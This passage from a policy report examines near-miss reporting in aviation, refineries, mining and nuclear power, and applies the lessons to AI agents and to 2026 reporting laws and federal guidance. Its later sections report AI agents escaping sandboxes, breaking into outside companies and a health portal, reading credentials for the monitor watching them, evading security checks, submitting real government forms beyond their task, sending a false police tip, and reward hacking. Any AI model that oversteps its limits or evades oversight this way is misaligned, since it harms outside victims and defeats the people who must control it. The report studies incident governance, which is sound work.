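The number of reports can also rise without any change in danger. Reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System increased tenfold between 1983 and 1991 while accident rates stayed about the same, according to *Flirting with Disaster*, a 2005 article by James Phimister, Vicki Bier and Howard Kunreuther in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise may only mean that more people are taking part. The article contrasts this with railways that automatically record every train that passes a red signal, where an increase does mean that the railway has become less safe.

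Radar and other tracking data can give aviation a similar automatic count. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter collided with an airliner approaching Reagan airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, then examined earlier flights near the airport. It found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and a commercial aeroplane were less than one nautical mile apart horizontally and less than 400 feet vertically. On 85 of these occasions, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically.

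These encounters were on the causal path to a collision, since two aircraft that come close enough collide. There was one later collision, or about 1 per 15,000 encounters by the wider definition and 1 per 85 by the narrower one, so the apparent danger depends heavily on the definition. Many of the 15,214 encounters may have been routine flights in which both crews were where they should have been. The 85 are a better warning because less had to go wrong for a collision to follow, but with so few of them, it would take longer to notice a change in their frequency.

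Road-safety researchers have a way to use the measured distances themselves instead of choosing a cut-off. Cameras at a junction record how many seconds separate vehicles whose paths cross, where a gap of zero would be a crash. The researchers take the smallest gap from each day and fit a curve to these values using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a series. They then extend the curve to zero, which gives an estimated crash rate even if the cameras never recorded a crash. In the simplest version, where *m* is the typical smallest gap in a day and *s* measures how much it varies from day to day:

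chance of a crash per day ≈ e^(−m/s)

Suppose *m* is 1.5 seconds and *s* is 0.2 seconds. The chance of a crash is then about 0.00055 a day, or one crash every five years. If *s* is 0.25 seconds, the estimate rises to one crash every thirteen months. These numbers are invented, but they show how sensitive the method is to *s*. A month of filming would barely be enough to tell the two values apart.

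The method also assumes that crashes are the most extreme cases of whatever produces near collisions. Suppose that in most near collisions the driver saw the other car and braked late, while in most crashes the driver never saw it. Crashes and near collisions would then have different causes, and the curve would give the wrong crash rate no matter how much footage researchers collected. Researchers can check the estimates against crash records at busy junctions, but an AI developer has no such records for an accident that has never happened.

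### Precursors that came to nothing

Major accidents nearly always turn out to have had precursors. Burst tyres had punctured Concorde fuel tanks on five flights before a Concorde crashed in 2000, according to the Issues in Science and Technology article. Rubber seals called O-rings had partly failed on several space shuttle flights before the same kind of failure destroyed Challenger in 1986. Debris had struck shuttles on many missions before a piece of insulating foam fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

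Lists like this contain only cases that ended in disaster, which makes precursors look like excellent predictors. Someone deciding whether to ground an aircraft needs to know how often a precursor leads to an accident. Working that out requires also counting the burst tyres, worn seals and falling debris that weren't followed by an accident.

The Texas City figures are more useful because the CSB counted every startup in the period, including the uneventful ones. The liquid rose above the gauge in 15 startups, and only the last ended in an explosion. The CSB looked at this unit only because it had exploded, so an escalation probability of one in 15 is almost certainly too high. Other refineries may have overfilled their towers for years without an accident, and the count would have to include those startups too. The Reagan airport ratios have the same bias, since investigators compiled them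 after the collision.

To avoid the bias, researchers have to choose the precursor and the group of sites before they know where the accidents will happen. The mine study comes close to this. It included almost 27,000 mines that had no deaths in the period, and it used records that each mine had filed before the following year's outcomes were known. Its modest odds ratios are therefore better evidence than a dozen stories of ignored warnings. AI developers could run a similar study if they logged every attempt by an agent to leave its sandbox and followed up on all of them, including the many that would prove harmless.

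### How much a precursor raises the risk

A major accident remains unlikely even after a good predictor of one occurs. The study covered roughly 200,000 mine-years, of which 668, or about 3 in every 1,000, included a death. (The paper gives the share as almost 14 per cent, but its own counts rule that out.) After a permanently disabling injury, the risk of a death in the following year rose to about 20 in 1,000 by the higher estimate and about 4 in 1,000 by the lower one. So at least 98 per cent of mines that had one such injury would have no deaths the next year.

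That is enough to help a regulator decide which mines to inspect first, but it is far too weak to predict which mine will have a death next year. A manager who treated every such injury as a sign of imminent disaster would nearly always be wrong. Injuries with different causes from the accident can even mislead, as they did at Texas City.

An event that gets far along the path to a major accident is probably a much stronger predictor of one. The 85 closest encounters near Reagan airport suggest this, but nobody has measured how much stronger with a sample as good as the mine data.

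A precursor can be worth acting on even when nobody knows how likely it is to escalate. In July 1994, a distillation tower at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales filled for several hours with its outlet shut while the instruments misled the operators. Hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. The British safety regulator recommended that refineries install automatic devices to stop the flow into a tower before it overfills, and it addressed the lessons to the whole British industry, including BP. According to the CSB, BP's tower at Texas City had no such device eleven years later. BP could have seen the case for installing one without knowing whether an overfilled tower explodes one time in fifteen or one time in a thousand.

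## Which near misses should be reported, and what makes people report them?

Before a company can learn from an overfilled tower, it has to decide that it wants such events reported, and an operator has to report this one. If the reporting threshold is too high, people will leave out events that could have led to a disaster, especially kinds that nobody foresaw. If it is too low, analysts will spend their time on false alarms, and the National Academy of Engineering committee warned that people may then come to think the whole system has little value. This risk is greatest where every report obliges someone to investigate or fix something.

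The arithmetic is harsher than it looks. Suppose that a company collects 10,000 reports in a year and that 10 of them describe serious precursors. Its screening method catches 90 per cent of the serious events and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest:

10 × 0.90 = 9 serious events

9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 false alarms

The analysts receive about 509 events, and only one in 57 is serious. If each takes a day to investigate, that is more than two years' work for one person. Most of this work comes from harmless events that the screen flags by mistake. Its error rate on harmless events is small, but they outnumber serious ones by a thousand to one.

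Suppose a stricter screen wrongly flags only 1 per cent but catches just 6 of the 10 serious events. It saves about 400 days of work but misses three more serious events than the looser screen, so the looser screen takes about 133 extra days of work for each additional event it finds. That is a reasonable amount of work if one of those events could have destroyed a refinery, but too much if the worst outcome was a day's lost production.

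### Harm, barriers or estimated risk

A rule that requires reports only of events that do enough harm would exclude near misses, because they do none. It is the simplest rule, and harm is fairly easy to define and hard to deny. But Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents hurt nobody, and a harm threshold would have excluded all of those.

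A company can instead ask for reports of every event in which a barrier failed or had to act, whatever the result. This captures near misses, but only if the company knows which barriers matter. Estimated risk is closer to what everyone wants to measure, but analysts can estimate it only after they hear about the event, and they need a model of the accident sequences. The NRC therefore uses both criteria. Plant staff file licensee event reports for failures they can recognise without a calculation, and the NRC's analysts estimate the risk afterwards.

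American oil and chemical companies use both harm and barriers to decide which events to report. After the Texas City explosion, the Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute, a trade association, and the United Steelworkers union to develop a standard set of safety indicators. The institute published the standard, known as RP 754, in April 2010. Its *Process Safety Indicators for Major Accident Prevention* (2012) describes the standard's four tiers. The thresholds below come from a companion guide, *Process Safety Metrics Guide for Leading and Lagging Indicators* (2022), by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry body.

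| Tier | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Releases with greater consequences | A death, a fire costing at least $100,000, an official evacuation of the community |
| 2 | Releases with lesser consequences | A less serious injury, a fire costing between $2,500 and $100,000 |
| 3 | Challenges to barriers | A relief valve opens, a pressure exceeds its safe limit, a vessel fails an inspection |
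| 4 | How well the site manages safety | Training completed on time, maintenance checks done, emergency drills held |

A chemical release also counts in the top two tiers if it exceeds a set quantity within an hour, even if nothing ignites and nobody is hurt. Some of the vapour clouds that formed around Texas City's drum before 2005 might have qualified, depending on their size. The 15 startups in which liquid rose above the gauge would probably have belonged in Tier 3.

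Companies must also give each Tier 1 event severity points. A worker's death scores 9 points, and so does a release that hurts nobody but is between 9 and 27 times the threshold quantity. BP's injury rate had given no extra weight to either.

The standard requires companies to publish their Tier 1 and Tier 2 figures every year. Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators vary too much between sites for a fair comparison, so each site reports them to its own employees and need not publish them. The American Petroleum Institute says these two tiers offer the most opportunity for learning. Other companies are therefore least likely to hear about the near misses, as with United's warning in 1974.

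Any threshold gives companies a reason to argue about which side of it an event falls on. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that exploited vague wording by telling the American road-safety regulator that faults in their cars were not safety defects. One later recalled cars for those same faults. Precise wording has loopholes too. Some states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting rules, and companies did not report breaches even when the thieves had also stolen the encryption key. In states that closed the loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13 per cent.

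A list of reportable events can't include a danger nobody has thought of, so the National Academy of Engineering committee advised that even a system with strict definitions may need a way to report an unexpected event that someone judges severe.

### Collecting widely, investigating selectively

Aviation and nuclear power both ease the trade-off by collecting many reports, reviewing each one briefly, and investigating only a few in depth. In the example above, suppose that a second reviewer with the same error rates briefly reviews the 509 flagged events. About 8 serious events and 25 false alarms would remain, so roughly one in four would be serious. The second review would miss one more serious event, but only about 33 events would need a full investigation instead of 509. It would remove fewer false alarms if both reviewers tend to misjudge the same events.

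NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is much larger than the NRC's programme and sets almost no threshold for reports. Anyone can report anything they consider a safety problem. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read and roughly categorise each report within five working days, then choose some for detailed analysis. If a report describes a current hazard, they warn an organisation that can deal with it. In 2023, for example, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted cross that marks a closed area of pavement.

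NASA had sent about 8,150 warnings by April 2026, or one for every 280 reports, although several reports often describe the same event. The contract for processing the reports costs about $3 million a year, according to NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing. That is about $24 for each of the 126,000 aviation reports NASA expects in a year.

A low cost per report can also mean too few analysts. The system's director, Linda Connell, said in an older article from the news organisation InvestigateWest that its funding had been flat since 1997 while reports reached record levels. Her staff fully processed only 20 per cent of them. NASA does not investigate events independently, so its analysts depend on what the person reporting writes or tells them by telephone.

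### Why people stay silent

*Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting* (van der Schaaf and Kanse, 2004) summarizes how researchers have usually explained why people don't report incidents. The explanations are of four kinds: people fear punishment or embarrassment, expect managers to do nothing, accept incidents as part of the job, or find reporting too much trouble. The paper then describes a workplace that these explanations did not fit.

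A Dutch chemical plant with 200 employees guaranteed that nobody would be punished for reporting, and staff and contractors sent in about two reports a day. Yet in a sample of 50 reports, very few people described a mistake of their own, even one they had corrected before it did any damage.

To find out why, van der Schaaf and Kanse asked one of the plant's five shifts to keep confidential diaries for 15 working days. Twenty-one of the 24 operators took part, and they recorded 33 mistakes they had made and corrected. They said they would have reported only three of these. The reasons they gave for most of the other 30 were that there was nothing to learn, the system was not meant for such events, they had fully recovered from the mistake, or no damage remained. Nobody mentioned fear or shame, which surprised some of the managers. The operators also thought that these mistakes, if uncorrected,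 could have been as serious as the events people normally reported.

The study covered one shift at a plant with an unusually good reporting culture, so the result may not hold where managers punish people. Some operators may also have been reluctant to admit fear, even in a private diary. Still, nine out of ten corrected mistakes at this plant went unreported despite a promise of no punishment.

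Those missing reports can distort an analyst's estimate of how reliably operators correct their own mistakes. Suppose operators make 100 mistakes and correct 90 of them. If they report all 10 uncorrected mistakes but only 9 of the corrected ones, they will appear to leave more than half of their mistakes uncorrected, when the true rate is one in ten. Mistakes will also seem much rarer than they are, because only 19 of the 100 were reported.

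Fear does matter in medicine. Health workers are more likely to report an event if a patient came to harm, and van der Schaaf and Kanse cite a study that attributes their reluctance to medical culture, the emphasis on blame and the threat of lawsuits. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report if courts could not demand the reports, though some of them might still not do so.

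The psychologist James Reason listed five conditions for a good reporting culture: protection from discipline, confidentiality, a collector separate from the regulator, quick and useful feedback, and an easy way to report. The first three address fear, so they would have done little for the Dutch operators, who thought their corrected mistakes were of no interest to anyone. Van der Schaaf and Kanse recommended that the plant's managers tell staff clearly that they wanted to learn from successful recoveries.

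### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

American aviation had good reason to deal first with pilots' fear of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched a voluntary reporting programme in the spring of 1975, a few months after the TWA crash near Dulles. But the FAA can fine pilots and suspend their licences, which makes it a poor choice to receive their reports. Connell told AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, that the airline pilots' union had refused to let the reports go to the FAA. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots and already employed specialists in human error, agreed in August 1975 to collect the reports and began work in April 1976.

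A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant fills in a form, nearly always online. The person's name and contact details go on a separate strip. An analyst can telephone the reporter with questions until NASA returns the strip, stamped with the date as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy of the strip. The analysts remove anything that could identify the people or the airline, and NASA destroys the original report.

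The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what the reporter gets in return. The FAA promises not to use the report as evidence against anyone. If it learns of a violation in another way, it can still find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspension provided that:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
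- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

Reports of crimes and accidents get no confidentiality. NASA passes them to the authorities with the names still attached.

The system received about 400 reports a month in its early days. By April 2026 it was generally receiving more than 10,000 a month and had collected over 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). About 85 per cent of reports now come from airlines' internal schemes, so fewer people choose to write to NASA than these figures suggest.

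The waiver explains only some of the reports. Tamuz found that some pilots send just a few facts, apparently only to protect themselves, while some describe in detail how a violation nearly led to an accident. Others report dangers that involved no violation, so they gain nothing from the waiver.

NASA also runs a similar scheme for American railways, but it has been much less successful. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and that some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA expects about 4,000 railway reports a year for roughly the same contract cost as the aviation scheme, or about $750 per report. A neutral collector and a promise of confidentiality were evidently not enough to persuade most companies to join.

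### The case against protection

Protecting people who report near misses has drawbacks. A pilot who was unintentionally careless can avoid a suspension by filing a report. The public cannot find out which airline had a near miss, and NASA withholds identifying details from freedom-of-information requests. A passenger might reasonably want that information, and so might a lawyer looking for warnings that an airline ignored before a crash.

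Removing names can also make flying less safe. Tamuz points out that nobody can use NASA's data to find and correct a problem at a particular airline. The joint programme at American Airlines does not have this limitation.

Accountability also prevents some harm. Wei and Heim cite research on American states that required companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. Identity theft complaints fell by about 10 per cent on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Secrecy has contributed to harm in some product-safety cases, where manufacturers used confidential settlements and court orders to hide defects from the public.

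Defenders of the aviation scheme can reply that it protects the report but leaves the FAA free to investigate the event, using evidence from inspectors, witnesses and air traffic control. The public can also search a database of reports with the names removed, which gives it more information than it would have if pilots kept quiet. The five-year condition stops a pilot with a recent violation from using the waiver again.

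The main uncertainty is how many reports would be lost without protection. Nobody has tested this by removing the protection. NASA says the loss would be significant, and 640 public comments on its 2025 filing overwhelmingly supported the value of its reporting schemes. But NASA runs the system, and many of the commenters probably benefit from it. The Dutch diaries and the pilots who report without needing a waiver suggest that some reports would still arrive. The reports most likely to disappear are those of a pilot's own lapse of attention that no instrument recorded.

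An organisation could pursue both learning and accountability by running a separate scheme for each. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both well, because the threat of a fine discourages the candour that learning requires. In aviation, accident reports go to investigators with names attached, while near-miss reports go to NASA without names. This arrangement seems right where one person is the only source of the information. The argument for protecting reporters is much weaker when the organisation's own records would reveal the event to any inspector allowed to read them.

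### When software files the report

Many near misses involving AI agents are of this kind, recorded in logs that developers can search with software for signs of trouble. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the two-stage approach. Fast filters check a model's inputs and outputs as it runs, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and other monitors periodically review the stored logs. Such software doesn't withhold reports to protect its reputation. If designed to detect them, it can also record an agent's harmless or corrected mistakes, which the Dutch operators left out of their reports.

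The number of events rises sharply, however. Suppose the 10 serious events are hidden among 10 million agent sessions instead of 10,000 reports. A screen that wrongly flags 5 per cent would produce 500,000 false alarms. To get back to 500, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.005 per cent. More automated stages help only if they don't make the same mistakes. Sidhu and colleagues warn that checking alerts already takes a lot of human effort, and tired reviewers could easily dismiss an event, as the Dutch operators did, because it did no damage and they had seen it before.

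Developers will still need human reporters. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. That study covered faults in running services, so the share could be quite different for agents that escape from a sandbox. Engineers who notice such an escape may fear their employer as much as pilots fear the FAA.

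With automated monitoring, though, most of the fear of reporting shifts from the individual to the company. The company decides what triggers an alert, how long to keep the logs and who outside may see them. It has reason to be cautious about all three, since a log of near misses could help a rival, alarm customers or become evidence in a lawsuit. In an example from another industry, *Self-Reporting Untoward Events to External Controllers* (Etienne, 2010) examines the motives of managers at a French chemical plant who failed to report to regulators.

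Immunity is harder to justify for a company than for a pilot. The company profits from the activity that creates the risk, and it has the resources to design its records with the immunity in mind. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where competition discourages sharing and there are almost no unions to help run a reporting scheme. They also note that a relationship as close as the FAA's with the airlines could raise fears that AI companies would capture their regulator.

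A narrower agreement might work, in which a regulator does not penalise a company for what it discloses in a prompt near-miss report but can still act on the event itself and on anything that caused harm. The regulator would also need the right to inspect a sample of the company's logs, because otherwise it could not tell a company with few near misses from one that had set its alert threshold too high. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses, so developers still decide what to record and whom to tell, except in cases the law covers.

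## What must AI developers report today?

In 2026, the law required AI developers to report very little of what their agents did. Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that no American federal law clearly requires a company to disclose that an agent has escaped. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have reporting laws, but the New York and Illinois laws don't take effect until January 2027, and all four base their reporting thresholds mainly on harm.

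Several events from 2026 show where those thresholds lie. In the summer, OpenAI agents escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. Another OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, which it did by emailing a general public inbox. Google's Gemini model broke into three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

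*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. The department processed none of them.

### One definition in three states

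Of the three state laws, only California's is already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about any *critical safety incident* within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify:

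- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

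A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

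Only the deception clause could cover a near miss, because the rest of the definition applies only when someone has been hurt or something damaged. The Hugging Face breach came close to meeting that clause. The agents ran code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, found that the agents had evaded automated security checks at both companies.

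GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* records that California officials nevertheless said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Their view is defensible because the deception clause covers evading a monitor only if the event also shows a higher risk of something that could kill or injure more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The theft of four code repositories could lead to that outcome only through several further steps. Anyone who thinks those steps unlikely can conclude in good faith that the company has nothing to report. If the NRC had used such a definition in 1977, it would not have required a report of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse.

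If a critical safety incident could soon kill or badly injure someone, the law shortens the deadline to 24 hours, and the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But on a literal reading, this rule only speeds up reports of events that already count as critical safety incidents. Suppose an AI agent is running uncontrolled in a hospital's network but has not deceived its developer or hurt anyone yet. The danger may be imminent, but the event does not clearly fit any of the four kinds of incident.

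A report on a qualifying event need not contain much. The form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use, but not what caused the event or which barriers failed. A developer can amend its report later, so it has less reason to wait until an investigation is complete before filing.

New York and Illinois shorten the deadline but keep essentially the same definition. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the act has the same deception clause and 24-hour rule as SB 53. The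 state opened a portal on 10 November where large developers must register, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general announced an enforcement team a week later.

Illinois's governor signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's law. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, developers will report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, again within 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the law is also the first to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models. An auditor might find near misses that the company had no duty to report.

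A shorter deadline makes no difference for events below the reporting threshold. Fischer and Presta judge that no breakout so far, including the Medicare and Gemini cases, has clearly met the states' definition. The laws also don't generally require a developer to tell the victim. Developers ordinarily report to a state agency, so even if an Australian breach had qualified, the developer would have reported it to California but not necessarily to the Australian government.

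California's deadline also starts when the developer discovers the event, so a company that seldom reads its logs can take longer to report an event without missing the deadline. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months, but most of it passed before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip. If the event had been serious enough for SB 53 to apply, Anthropic could still have met the 15-day deadline.

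Some researchers think the states are regulating too few companies, or the wrong ones. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that a threshold based on training computation can't account for agents, whose danger depends more on their autonomy, their tools and where people use them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that publicly available models running on local machines could power a worm, a program that spreads itself from device to device. A developer that has released its model's weights may never learn about such an event. Matias and Zhang would therefore extend reporting to companies that build on or deploy a model.

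### The European duty

The EU's AI Act does not require companies to report near misses either. Article 55 requires companies that provide general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning the most powerful ones, to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. According to Fischer and Presta, a serious incident is one that leads to death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Hugging Face breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said in guidance that cybersecurity breaches count as serious incidents, but the guidance is not binding.

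A second gap is that the duties under Article 55 begin when a company places a model on the market. OpenAI says that an internal research model it never released was the main driver of the breach. If the Act doesn't cover such models, it leaves out the stage when a developer knows least about what a new model will do. A company could reply that the Act regulates products and an unreleased model isn't one, but the breach affected Hugging Face even though the model was unreleased.

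OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach, though it remains unclear whether the company had to. The Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, which may settle whether reporting was required. The answer matters beyond this case because a company that reports without a clear duty and is then investigated may hesitate to report the next event. But a regulator that accepted any notification, however thin, would learn little from it.

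"Without undue delay" is also less exact than 72 hours. A company can take a month without meaning to hide anything, as OpenAI did in Australia while it waited to finish its internal investigation. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. A fixed deadline for a first notice, with a fuller report to follow, would address such delays better than a general instruction to be prompt.

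### What developers report by choice

Most of what outsiders know about these events comes from disclosures that no law clearly required. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR and Redwood Research investigate it. Anthropic itself told the State Department about the visa applications, and it published an account of several other unintended actions by its models. These documents contain far more than California's form covers. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment, which is a form of reward hacking.

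But a company that reports by choice also chooses the time, the audience and the level of detail. Google made its disclosure about Gemini only after a journalist had found the story. The public can't tell how many similar events journalists have missed.

The White House has tried to make disclosure compulsory without a new law. On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic's report, President Trump's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but its statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement. A few days later, the task force assigned Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design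 a process for companies to notify federal officials. He was still discussing a common protocol with the companies in mid-November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*.

Three federal agencies published more precise guidance on 16 October: NIST, the government's standards institute; the NSA, an intelligence agency; and CISA, which protects civilian networks. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents. It defines a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or safeguards its operator has set. The definition applies whether or not anyone outside the company is affected, and whether the agent was in development, under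 evaluation or in use.

A control *near-miss* is an event that did not become a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". The agencies set their threshold a step earlier than safety engineers usually do. If an agent leaves its sandbox and harms nothing, engineers would call that a near miss, but the agencies count it as an incident. For the agencies, a near-miss is something like an agent finding a hole in the sandbox and being stopped before it gets out. A hole that no agent has yet found may not count, because the definition refers to an occurrence and a hole is a standing condition, like the missing relay at Davis-Besse.

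All the events described above would probably qualify as control incidents. So would an event in late May, weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, when a team at OpenAI saw models in testing reach the open internet from their sandbox. Nobody outside OpenAI heard about it at the time. A nuclear plant operator would have had to report an event of this kind.

The definition excludes some dangerous events. If an outsider hides instructions in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, and therefore not as the primary cause of a control incident. This makes the category more useful to researchers studying what agents do unprompted. A company following the guidance would have to record such attacks separately, as ordinary cybersecurity incidents.

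The last three practices are for companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Hoefer adds that the guidance creates channels for reporting incidents and near misses to the three agencies, and calls for tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and a report after each event. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. A company would break no rule by failing to coordinate with affected parties, so victims depend on the company choosing to do so.

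California could give voluntary federal guidance some legal force. The reporting section of SB 53, as reproduced by CounselStack, allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer may then follow that document instead, but it violates California law if it fails to meet the document's standards. The October practices might be eligible, but a developer would have little reason to choose their wider duty over California's narrower one unless it wanted a single procedure for every government.

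### GovAI's proposals

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed seven changes to the state and European rules on 18 September 2026, before most of these federal measures. Two of them would make reporting mandatory for near misses and extend it to events during training, evaluation and internal use. Under such a rule, OpenAI would probably have had to report the escape in late May. A regulator would then have had the chance to act, though nobody knows whether it would have done so.

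Other proposals aim to help investigators find out more. GovAI wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. It thinks the voluntary investigations of 2026 produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited. Attribution matters most to victims, because a company that finds an intruder in its servers needs to know that it was an agent, and whose, before it can ask anyone for the logs.

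Preserving data is probably the cheapest of the seven and the hardest to make up for later if skipped. Matias and Zhang argue that models trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, have an incentive to mislead testers and incident investigators. If so, investigators can't rely on an agent's own account of what it did and need the record of its commands.

GovAI would also require developers to plan how to fix what failed, have someone check that they carried out the plans, and make sure the lessons reach the rest of the industry. California, New York, Illinois and the EU receive reports, but GovAI notes that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely. Without such sharing, most of the lesson of Davis-Besse never reached other plants. The remaining proposal is to pilot *safe harbour* arrangements, which protect a company from some legal consequences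 of what it reports early and candidly.

### Objections to wider reporting

Volume is the obvious objection. The federal agencies themselves advise companies to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses in their systems. Suppose that ten developers each record 200 such events a week. That makes 104,000 reports a year, not far below the 126,000 that NASA expects from aviation. At NASA's cost of about $24 per report, a first reading of them all would cost roughly $2.5 million:

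10 × 200 × 52 × $24 ≈ $2.5 million

So a government could read the reports but investigate only a small fraction of them. In their guidance, the agencies already ask companies to score the severity of incidents and near misses. A regulator could require a prompt report of any escape that reached an outside system and accept a quarterly count of the rest. Large developers already send California a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and could include the count there. Those summaries do not currently have to list any events.

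Companies have a stronger objection, which is that reporting could expose them to legal action. Hoefer points out that a candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to another developer. After the Hugging Face breach, fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its documents, and Alabama's attorney general later sent a subpoena.

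The White House has moved towards a safe harbour for companies that report cyber threats. In a memo dated 7 December 2026, it asked federal agencies to spend the next twelve months encouraging companies to share threats voluntarily, and to propose ways of easing the liability that reporting can bring (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies would still have to fix the weaknesses they report. The memo gives them no protection yet, and it covers threats that companies face, which may or may not include a company's own agent. A promise by federal agencies also might not prevent action by a state attorney general or a private lawsuit. An earlier federal law protected companies that shared threat data with the government, but Congress let that protection lapse in January.

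California and New York instead keep incident reports confidential by exempting them from their public-records laws. From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may cover almost no incidents if no breakout has met the threshold. Even with more incidents, aggregation would remove the details that developers could learn from. NASA removes names from pilots' reports but keeps the account of what happened so that other pilots can learn from it. A developer would learn nothing about its own sandbox from a statement that three companies had four incidents. However, so few companies are large enough to train these models that a detailed account might reveal which company wrote it, even without a name.

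Detailed reports could also help attackers, since an account of how an agent escaped a sandbox could help others repeat the escape. California requires officials to weigh cybersecurity and trade secrets before they pass a report to other agencies. It would probably be better to tell other developers about a weakness first, and the public after those developers have had time to fix it. Software companies already disclose newly found flaws this way. The method works less well when the weakness comes from how a model was trained, because developers can't fix that in a week.

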